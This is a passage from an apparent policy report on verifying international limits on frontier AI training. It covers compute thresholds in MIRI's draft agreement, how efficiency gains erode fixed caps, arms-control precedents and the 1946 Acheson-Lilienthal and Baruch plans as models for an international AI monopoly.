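The commitments could instead come from equipment on the network cables. This equipment doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two sides could build it together or test it thoroughly. Harack and colleagues think such devices could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, although they leave open how much time and money installing them at scale would take. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one such method, which produces raw evidence of how a cluster uses its compute. Inspectors would still have to check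 that evidence against the rules.

A cruder method is to restrict the network. Operators could connect 128 chips to each other at high speed but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry a finished model's text inputs and outputs, but not the much larger amount of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the code. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology. The method would become less reliable if developers found ways to train models with less communication between chips.

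All these methods depend on AI running in data centres. Harack and colleagues expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of effort, because these weapons move around and armed forces will not want outsiders to examine them.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors can count chips, check the cabling and confirm that machines are switched off. Inspections could start soon, and governments already accept similar arrangements in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every American commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites worldwide. But an inspector inside a data centre may see commercial and military secrets, so governments are more likely to resist inspections than any other verification method.

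Whistleblowers could reveal projects that inspectors don't know where to find. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff to be effective against a wide range of violations. Harack and colleagues note that governments can set up such schemes comparatively quickly, but think an agreement should not depend on these schemes alone, because people are too unreliable and the security problems too serious.

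A covert project that needs hundreds of engineers gives many people the chance to report it. If AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* combines most of these methods. It was written by members of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. The paper presents its numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

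| What the rule covers | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Training below these bans | Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report and approval by inspectors |
| Small training runs | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Groups of chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared and monitored facilities |

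The ban is strict enough to rule out new models the size of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models of that size, and the draft allows exceptions to the ban for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would prohibit training runs above a specific amount of compute. MIRI's limit is the lowest, at 10²⁴ FLOP. One of the others sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, and two set it at 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's.

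The limit on groups of chips is meant to make small secret projects impractically slow. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the limit by accident. MIRI's team calculates that 16 chips would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP with fast, low-precision arithmetic. At the slower speed in the illustration above, they would take five years.

The draft would give each country 120 days to bring its larger groups of chips into declared facilities and submit a register. The country would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A thousand chips can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP between two updates, so the draft also requires continuous monitoring on site. Inspectors and cameras would be present, power and network traffic would be measured, and declared work would be rerun to check it. If inspectors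 couldn't establish what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

To train a model with more than 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so either country could veto it. An international technical body would coordinate the checks and could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities.

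Any party could request a challenge inspection of a suspected violation, and the accused country would have to give access within 24 hours once the Executive Council called for one. But the council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of a project it was hiding. A refusal would look suspicious, and the other country would still have its own intelligence services, but it would have no right to enter the suspected site.

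Even without a veto, the procedure might be too slow to stop a training run on a large hidden cluster. A country that asks another for an explanation may wait up to five days for an answer, and in that time 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The response to a proven violation could start with sanctions and escalate to sabotage or military strikes on data centres.

MIRI's team considered an option with a longer breakout time, in which governments would destroy existing chips and dismantle the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft keeps the chips so that people can continue to use existing AI, and relies on monitoring to make up for the shorter warning.

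### How better algorithms erode a fixed threshold

Suppose again that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP when an agreement begins, and the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP. If better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, the compute needed falls 27-fold in three years. If the yearly gain is sixfold, it falls 216-fold.

| Years since agreement | FLOP needed at 3 times a year | FLOP needed at 6 times a year |
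|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

After three years at the slower rate, the dangerous capability still requires about four times what the cap allows, and it comes within the cap a little over a year later. At the faster rate, it comes within the cap after about two years and seven months. From then on, someone could reach the capability without exceeding the cap.

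The time available to catch a hidden project also shrinks. At the start of the agreement, it would take 10,000 hidden chips 290 days to reach the dangerous capability. Three years later, it would take them 11 days at the slower rate and about 32 hours at the faster one. Inspections that were fast enough in the first year could therefore be far too slow by the fourth, even if the violator has acquired no more chips.

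Governments could lower the cap each year as training becomes more efficient, but then they would have to police much smaller projects. After three years at the faster rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take 4.6 × 10²¹. Five chips could do that in about a month, and MIRI's draft would let anyone keep up to 16 chips outside monitored facilities.

The actual rate of efficiency improvement is uncertain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses an estimate of threefold a year from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). That study found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to 14 months. At those rates, efficiency would multiply by between 1.8 and 5.3 each year, or by between about 6 and 150 over three years. The illustration's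 sixfold annual rate is slightly above the study's annual range. But the study covers language models from 2012 to 2023, so it doesn't establish how fast efficiency is improving now.

Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A jump of this size during an agreement could leave governments little time to adjust the cap.

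MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well as training. It covers work on more efficient training methods, better AI chips and ways to train models outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI's team estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly keep track of a group that small, although doing so would seriously intrude on the lives of people who may have done nothing wrong.

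Research is still harder to supervise than chips, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on a new idea. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers need compute to test their ideas, so controlling chips also helps limit research. The paper also predicts that AI systems will automate much of this research. Inspectors would then have to monitor what existing models are doing as well as who is training new ones, and MIRI's team thinks verifying how a model is used is much harder than verifying its creation.

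In Gan's model, a country that advances secretly during a pause reaches the paused frontier sooner as its computing power grows, even if algorithms don't improve, so the others have less time to respond. The paused leader still stays ahead for longer than its initial lead suggests, because a follower learns partly from the leader and gets less of this help as the gap closes. Gan finds that two countries can sustain a pause only while the monitoring needed to deter either from breaking it costs no more than either gains from cooperation. He calculates that verified safety research by both countries extends this period to month 25.5, and that halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

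## Whether major powers would accept inspection

Most checks that governments could use soon would require letting a rival's inspectors, or at least its equipment, into their data centres. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that great powers would allow this, partly because they know of no clear case in which major powers agreed to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that no other weapon or tool could replace.

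Smaller states have accepted such restrictions, most obviously under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They could do so because a great power could promise them more security than they would have gained by arming themselves. The United States and China have no stronger protector, so the relevant evidence is the agreements great powers have made with each other.

### Three apparent precedents

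Major powers did agree not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons when they signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that they gave up little. Biological weapons could harm the side that used them, and nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. British analysts wrote at the time that biological warfare had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The ban also suited the great powers because it denied poorer states a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The signatories didn't think inspections could work, so they signed a treaty without them, which the Soviet Union then flagrantly violated.

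The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in space. Compliance is easy to check because other states can see what is in orbit. The treaty limits deployment rather than research, so a state that catches a rival deploying a weapon can respond faster than if it had to start a research programme from nothing. The superpowers had also largely given up on space weapons by the time they signed.

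The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that these defences would not have changed the strategic balance, and point out that the United States withdrew once the technology began to look viable. They describe the treaty as a limit on deployment, but Article V also banned developing or testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the Nixon administration wanted an advantage from the treaty as well as disarmament and stability. If it sought an advantage by limiting missile defences, it presumably thought they could matter.

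### Harder cases

Other agreements test the claim more severely.

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Number, tonnage and guns of large warships | Spies and press reports | Aircraft and land forces |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Their own sensors | Underground tests |
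| INF Treaty, 1987 | All land-based intermediate-range missiles | Satellites and inspections | Longer-range missiles, and missiles on ships and aircraft |
| START I, 1991, and New START, 2010 | Number of long-range nuclear weapons | Satellites and inspections | The nuclear weapons they kept |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Development, production, stockpiling and use | Inspections | Nuclear and conventional weapons |

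The Washington Naval Treaty is a difficult case for Emery-Xu and colleagues' argument, and they list it without discussing it. Large warships were central to naval power in 1922 and had no obvious substitute. The treaty's limits on tonnage and guns also restricted the kind of ship a navy could build, much as a cap on training compute restricts the kind of AI model a company can build. Still, every signatory kept a fleet and could improve its ships within the limits. The treaty and its successor held back naval competition until the mid-1930s, when political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon the limits.

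The parties did this without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that large warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and journalists could find out about them in time. The British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns.

START I and New START let each side inspect the other's bases, even though they covered nuclear weapons, which are the most powerful weapons and have no real substitute. In their appendix of arms-control treaties since 1868, Emery-Xu and colleagues wrongly list only "national technical means" for both, meaning a state's own satellites and other sensors. The appendix makes the same mistake about the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, under which the Soviet Union also accepted on-site inspections, though these posed little threat to its military secrets. The appendix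 also leaves out the 1963 test ban and lists national technical means for the Biological Weapons Convention, although the paper's main text correctly says that the convention has no verification provisions.

These mistakes weaken the broader statement that major powers have been unwilling to allow invasive monitoring. Washington and Moscow sent inspectors to each other's military sites for years, although Russia withdrew its sites from New START inspections in 2022, more than three years before the treaty expired. The mistakes don't refute the claim about development, because the START treaties limited how many weapons each side had but left both free to design new ones.

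The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than START, because it bans development and has an intrusive inspection system. Emery-Xu and colleagues list it as a precedent for international verification. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman report that during the negotiations in 1984, the US Office of the Secretary of Defense supported unimpeded access to all military or government-owned facilities. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that the Soviet Union could then get into unrelated secret sites by filing a complaint. The United States nevertheless joined the convention.

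Great powers have let inspectors in, banned the development of some weapons, and capped the number of weapons they considered indispensable, but they have not yet done all three for the same technology. A cap on the number of AI chips would resemble START, while a ban on large training runs would go further because it would limit development.

### What counts as a substitute

Without the substitute condition, the Chemical Weapons Convention would be a counterexample. Emery-Xu and colleagues can answer that states with nuclear weapons and modern air forces didn't need poison gas. This is plausible, but they could give the same answer for almost any treaty. Governments rarely give up their only means of doing something important, so a historian who looks for a substitute afterwards will usually find one. Emery-Xu and colleagues could also dismiss a counterexample by saying the weapon wasn't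 "powerful", but one can say that of any weapon states gave up.

The claim can be properly tested only if someone judges what job a weapon did, and what else could have done it, without relying on the fact that states gave it up. The case of biological weapons meets this condition well, because the British analysts gave their view at the time. The evidence on missile defence is weaker, because Emery-Xu and colleagues rely on a historian's later judgement that it would have changed little. The Washington treaty remains a partial exception even under a strict test.

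It is also unclear how the condition applies to AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave the question open. If frontier AI mainly helps a country deter attack, nuclear weapons might be a substitute, and limits on AI would fit the pattern of earlier treaties. If it also helps design weapons, break into computers and grow the economy, no single substitute exists.

The absence of a precedent is weaker evidence than it might seem, because so few technologies meet all the conditions. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, and the 1946 plan to control them failed. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed ambitious limits again at Reykjavík in 1986, so leaders have at least taken such ideas seriously.

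Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers signed arms-control agreements partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, and that both feared such challenges could increase the risk of conflict between them. On this view, the United States and China might accept limits on AI if both were more worried about other countries catching up than about each other. At present they seem much more worried about each other.

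### Why inspection is hard to make safe

The record of agreements between great powers doesn't explain why there are so few. Coe and Vaynman point out that arms races are expensive, so two states could both gain by agreeing not to have one. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for their failure to agree, is incomplete. A state can prove that it isn't cheating by giving inspectors enough access, and inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race.

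Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are hard to agree on because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base has no forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack it. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side does better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. If no level of inspection does both, the states can't make a deal.

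In the model, state A monitors state B, which may try to arm. The two also bargain over disputed issues, and A can offer B a better settlement in return for restraint. In each round, B can spend resources on an attempt to arm, which has a fixed chance of success. If the attempt fails, A may detect it, and detection is more likely if B has let inspectors in. A can respond by using force or by arming too.

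With all values counted from the next round, secret cheating doesn't pay as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λ(W − P) − c

Here λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and τ is the chance that A detects a failed one. S is the value a deal saves by avoiding conflict. W is what B gets once it has armed, P is what it gets if A punishes it, and c is the cost of an attempt. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain.

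If B has let inspectors in, the deal must also give A at least as much as it could get by exploiting what the inspectors have learned, and give B at least as much as it could get by expelling them and arming openly. If these two amounts add up to more than the total value of the disputed issues, no settlement can satisfy both states.

Suppose the issues are worth 100. In a conflict A would get 55 and B would get 40, with 5 lost to fighting or arming. B loses 5 if it tries to arm, and the attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, after which B would get 80. The numbers are invented, but they meet the model's assumptions.

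Satellites alone give A a 30 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt. Limited inspections raise this to 60 per cent and reveal enough to shift 1 point from B to A in any conflict. Unrestricted inspections raise it to 90 per cent but shift 5 points.

| Checks on B | Most B can get by complying | B arms secretly | B arms openly | B's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 45 | 45.8 | 43 | Arm secretly |
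| Limited inspections | 44 | 43.8 | 43 | Comply |
| Unrestricted inspections | 40 | 39.4 | 43 | Expel the inspectors and arm |

With satellites only, A must get at least the 55 it could get from a conflict, which leaves at most 45 for B. Secret arming is worth slightly more than that to B, so B cheats. With limited inspections, A could get 56 from a conflict, so B can get at most 44, which is just enough to make compliance its best choice.

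Unrestricted inspections would catch nearly all cheating, but the deal would still fail. State A could use what it learned from inspecting state B to get 60, so it would not leave B more than 40. B could do better by expelling the inspectors and trying to arm, which would get it 43. If satellites and unrestricted inspections were the only options, the two states would have an arms race that both would prefer to avoid.

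If inspections revealed nothing the inspector could use militarily, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempted the inspected state was to arm. Coe and Vaynman point out that this holds even if the inspected state can arm quickly and the inspector responds slowly, because the inspector would have faced the same danger without a deal.

That argument is less convincing for AI. In the model, each attempt to arm succeeds or fails by chance, and a failed attempt doesn't make B's next one more likely to succeed. But AI developers build on their earlier work, so a leader that pauses while its rival continues in secret could end up worse off than with no agreement.

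### Evidence from past negotiations

Between the world wars, the great powers capped large warships but not armies or air forces, and Coe and Vaynman's model explains the difference well. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making military aircraft and conscripts could expand an army quickly, so only inspectors could have checked limits on either. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few weapons and supplies it had, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to help defend it. The United States worried that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about American defences in the Philippines.

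Inspections can also make a government less safe from enemies at home. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but continued to obstruct the inspectors. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also handled Saddam's personal security, so inspectors who investigated it could have helped his enemies. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

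Better technology has sometimes made agreement possible. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces, but the Americans thought a freeze would need inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the time of the SALT I agreement in 1972, satellites could count missile silos and submarines but couldn't reliably count the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited the launchers instead.

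The INF negotiations are the most encouraging case for AI. Intermediate-range missiles moved on mobile launchers, often at night, so satellites were not enough to track them. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. Part of the problem was a Soviet factory that made both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty would ban, and the similar-looking SS-25, which it would allow.

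In the second round, the Americans asked for access to just one production site and designed a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders also came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two sides could then agree to inspections that were intrusive but much less dangerous than the original proposal.

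Governments in these cases often worried about what inspectors would learn, but they also disagreed about which weapons to limit and who would gain, so the cases don't show how often the worry about inspectors was decisive. Coe and Vaynman studied three settings whose arms races account for nearly 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but they don't claim that safer inspections would have prevented all of it.

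### What a data centre would give away

How much inspectors learn depends on how closely they have to look and what else is at the site. An agreement that only limits the number of chips in large data centres would need relatively little close inspection, because these buildings, like battleships, are big and slow to build. An agreement about what the chips compute is more like the failed limits on aircraft. The same chips can train a medical model or help plan an attack, and an inspector may need to see code and data to tell the difference.

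The other secrets at the site are a bigger problem. A data centre may hold a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. An inspector could copy them, learn training methods that would help a rival catch up, or discover what the armed forces use the model for. Emery-Xu and colleagues make a similar point about cyber weapons, which are useful almost entirely because they are secret. Listing a state's cyber weapons could make them useless, whereas artillery shells are just as useful after an inspector has counted them.

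An agreement might keep inspectors away from some of these secrets by covering only commercial data centres. Under the nuclear deal with Iran, inspectors similarly monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. But a government could evade such an AI agreement by moving a forbidden training run into a military data centre. Inspectors could also come across military secrets in commercial data centres if armed forces rent computing power there.

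Emery-Xu and colleagues think governments would more readily accept checks on companies than on their own projects, at least while companies lead AI research. A government might welcome an outside inspector who could assure others that its companies were following the rules. But Emery-Xu and colleagues don't expect governments to leave AI to companies for long. Verified limits might therefore be easier to agree on before the most advanced work moves into secret state projects.

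### Checks that reveal less

Supporters of verification can answer the worry about secrets with privacy-preserving checks, which could show a rival whether a state is complying without revealing its model or code, much as the INF sensor did for missiles. In the numerical example, suppose such a check gave A the same 90 per cent chance of detection as unrestricted inspections, but shifted only 1 point in a conflict instead of 5. A deal that had been impossible would become possible, because B could get up to 44 by complying, compared with 42.6 by arming secretly and 43 by arming openly.

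But A has to trust that the equipment in B's data centres works as promised, and B has to trust that it doesn't spy for A. If B can secretly tamper with the equipment and reduce the chance of detection below 55 per cent, B does better by arming secretly. If the equipment leaks enough to shift more than 2 points to A, B does better by expelling the inspectors.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that each side must know in detail how inspection equipment works to trust it, but that this knowledge also makes the equipment easier to sabotage or fool. They call for research on whether a design can be both trusted and secure. The INF sensor shows that rivals can sometimes agree on such equipment, but it only had to distinguish one type of missile from another.

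A neutral inspector could replace some of the equipment, but the parties would have to trust that inspector too. A state may suspect that the inspector will ignore a rival's cheating, or that the rival has placed spies on the inspection team. Governments have good reason for the second suspicion because the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

### Whether a leader wants the deal at all

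Even perfect verification would not persuade a government that prefers to keep its lead. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, distinguishes the technical problem of proving compliance from the question of why adversaries negotiate at all. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that any offer could persuade the United States or China to give up a large lead. Leaders may also overestimate how long a lead will last. Harry Truman insisted that the Soviets would "never" build an atomic bomb, although Robert Oppenheimer had made a strong case that they soon would.

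Sceptics also doubt that governments would act on what inspectors found. A National Institute for Public Policy (2026) paper argues that the US government is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the arms-control process, and so keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, even reliable detection might not deter cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that is caught loses the benefits of the deal, but a government that expects to keep those benefits has much less to fear from inspectors.

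A paper from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, argues more generally that verification makes rules on AI development fundamentally different from earlier rules on technologies with both civilian and military uses. It concludes that governments should try to shape AI development and prepare for its effects instead of trying to prevent it. This may be too pessimistic about agreements that only count chips in large data centres, for which the battleship treaties and START offer some encouragement. The argument is stronger against limits on what those chips compute, because inspectors would need to get much closer to the secrets each government most wants to keep.

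## What an international monopoly would be

Governments resist inspection because it exposes their secrets to rivals. An international monopoly would take the dangerous work away from the rival governments, leaving them fewer such secrets to protect. A group of American consultants reached this idea in 1946, after first trying to make inspection work.

In January 1946, a State Department committee appointed five consultants to study how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the group. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. After about seven weeks, the five concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that there was "no prospect of security"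 in a ban on atomic weapons that relied on inspection alone. The report is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee.

### Why the consultants gave up on inspection alone

Earlier American proposals had relied on openness and inspection. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior science advisers, recommended inspections by an international organisation and the free exchange of scientific information. In November 1945 Bush added a timetable, under which the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only in the last stage, once an inspection system was in place (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

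Such plans would have been hard to enforce because peaceful and military work on atomic energy begin with many of the same steps. A reactor that makes plutonium for power stations can also make it for bombs. If a treaty allows one use and forbids the other, inspectors have to work out what the owner intends. They would need to follow the material through every stage from the mine to the weapon, and to understand each plant as well as its operators do. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single uranium enrichment plant. The inspectors would also have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students.

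The consultants doubted that able people would want this job. They also expected an agency that only policed others to fall behind technically, and its inspectors might not recognise a factory that worked on an unfamiliar principle. The nations would remain rivals. Each would suspect the others of secretly preparing a bomb, which would give it a reason to start its own secret programme.

Barnard and colleagues still considered inspection vital, but wanted to make it easier. If only an international body may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine has broken the agreement, whatever they plan to do with the ore. Inspectors would only need to find out that the mine existed, which the group called a "red light".

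### What the Authority would run and what nations would keep

The body, to be called the Atomic Development Authority, would control only some atomic activities. According to Atomic Archive's text of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the disadvantages of a total monopoly were so great that they might have made international control unattainable. The consultants therefore classed an activity as dangerous if it helped solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw materials, turning them into plutonium or enriched uranium, and building the weapon.

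| Activity | Who would run it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority | They are the raw materials for a bomb |
| Enriching uranium and making plutonium | The Authority | Both can go into bombs |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | It must know more than anyone trying to evade it |
| Power reactors using denatured fuel | Nations, under licence | Turning the fuel into a few weapons might take two or three years |
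| Small research reactors | Nations, under licence | They hold and make too little material for a bomb |
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and science | Nations | They pose no threat |

Much of the nations' freedom depended on denatured fuel, which contains additives that make it unsuitable for explosives but leave it usable in a reactor. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from the Authority's own plants and thought the other half could be open to competition, mostly in reactors that ran on denatured fuel.

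On 9 April 1946 the Department of State announced that General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, had brought together leading scientists to assess how safe this was. Zaidi and Dafoe say that fuel cannot be denatured in the way the plan assumed, although people believed at the time that it could. If they are right, the line between safe and dangerous activities was based partly on a mistake.

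The consultants had prepared for errors of this kind by making it one of the Authority's permanent duties to redraw the line as knowledge improved. They also thought their task was easier because large-scale atomic energy needed uranium. They wrote that the problem would have been vastly harder if someone could soon get the energy from clay or iron. An AI monopoly would have to draw its line through computing power, which has many ordinary uses, and redraw it as training becomes more efficient.

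### How a seizure would serve as a warning

The Authority could not have defended a plant against the country where it stood. The consultants thought that a United Nations guard might be desirable, but that it could be little more than a token. They relied instead on spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among nations in a "strategic balance", so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs.

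The seizure itself would alert everyone, so detection time would be close to zero. In the copy of the report on Atomic Archive, the consultants estimate that a country would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. This breakout time would allow the other countries to respond.

An AI authority could spread its data centres in the same way, but it might get much less warning. A government that seizes a stock of uranium still has to build bombs, but one that seizes a data centre holding a finished model may be able to use or copy the model almost at once. The balance would then have to include models as well as chips.

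The plan also allowed for failure during the transition. The United States could keep making bombs at first and would release its knowledge in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten another industrial country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. If the arrangement collapsed early, the existing plants would still be on American soil. These terms reassured the Americans but gave the Soviet Union little reason to feel secure in the first years.

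### What Baruch changed

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates that they had come to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Baruch based his plan on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report but made it much tougher.

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the episode, the original plan relied on transparency and cooperation to deal with violations rather than on immediate punishment. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which could include atomic attack. He also wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters so that the Soviet Union could not block action against itself.

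Baruch's plan would have started with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal secret information before the United States gave up anything comparable, and the Americans could then have abandoned the process while losing little. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto. They also report that Baruch moved mining and refining from the Authority to private industry. If so, he weakened the plan's central idea, because the existence of a private uranium mine would no longer have been a warning sign by itself.

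Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch may have made these changes to look like the plan's author instead of a messenger, to protect the United States if the plan failed, and to keep the nuclear industry in private hands. They also mention a historian who thinks Baruch designed the plan as propaganda.

### Why the plan failed

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a different plan. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The Americans found this unacceptable because only they had weapons to destroy, and they would have had to destroy them before they could be sure that nobody else was building any. The plan was also close to the kind of agreement that Lilienthal's group had rejected.

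Each government wanted the other to take the first big risk. The Americans wanted to see the Soviet Union's resources before giving up the bomb, and the Soviet Union wanted them to give up the bomb first. Baruch concentrated on the veto, but Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value. If the agreement broke down, the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war, and a Security Council vote would not have changed that.

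In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The commission was disbanded in 1952, and a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, as the forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* recounts.

Historians disagree about how sincere the attempt was. A congressional study, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, calls it early and serious. Zaidi and Dafoe think the US administration had lost hope by mid-1946 and negotiated only for propaganda, and that the Soviet Union wanted propaganda too, along with information about the American programme. Both views can be right, since the consultants who designed the Authority seem to have believed in it much more than the governments that argued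 about it.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. The two countries distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. But they also warn against concluding too much from a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. The Authority never operated, so the failure of the negotiations is not evidence that it would have worked badly.

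### Three ways an AI monopoly could arise

Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the idea for AI. Like the 1946 plan, theirs would leave much outside the monopoly, so other organisations could still write code and analyse data, as long as nobody could create the most advanced AI without the international body. They compare it to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American plan for shared public computing, but under their proposal nobody else would be allowed to have comparable capabilities.

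States could create such a monopoly by treaty. They would give up their own most advanced projects, and the new body would take control of something essential, most obviously the supply of advanced chips, as the Authority would have done with uranium. The body might also keep its training methods secret. This way of creating a monopoly requires the most agreement at the start, because every state that could build a rival system must either accept the prohibition or be unable to get the chips.

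A coalition could also pool its resources until nobody else could catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States and the European Union might together get so far ahead that even other great powers would stop trying, which would have the same effect as a ban. But the coalition would have a monopoly only once its rivals had given up. Until then, it would still be competing with them, though with more money and chips than before.

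Third, the market could produce a monopoly that governments later put under international control. Economies of scale or a growing lead could leave only one developer. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as a possible advantage over the 1946 plan, because nuclear technology had no strong tendency to concentrate.

A treaty would establish international control and exclusivity together. A coalition or a market winner could gain exclusivity years before the rest of the world had any say. During those years it would have hegemony, or something close to it, and international control would depend on its choosing to share power.

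### Why a joint laboratory is not enough

Many people who want countries to cooperate on AI call for a "CERN for AI". CERN is the European physics laboratory whose members share the cost of the world's largest particle collider. It does not have a monopoly, because another country willing to pay could lawfully build its own collider of that size. The cost is the reason no other laboratory has one. ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, is similar.

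A laboratory of this kind would pool researchers, chips and money while companies and governments continued their own projects. For example, Ho and colleagues proposed an AI Safety Project that would bring leading researchers together to work on safety, and a separate partnership to widen access to advanced AI. Neither would stop others from developing frontier systems.

Such a laboratory could do valuable safety work, and governments would accept it much more easily than a monopoly. But it would do less to curb the race, and if it trained frontier models, it would add a competitor, as Airbus did in aviation. France, Germany, Spain and Britain built airliners together partly because they didn't want an American monopoly, and their joint venture became a strong rival to Boeing.

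A proposal's name therefore doesn't reliably show whether it would create a monopoly. A "CERN for AI" would be a joint laboratory, however large its budget, unless its members also closed their own frontier projects and kept others from starting any.

### MAGIC

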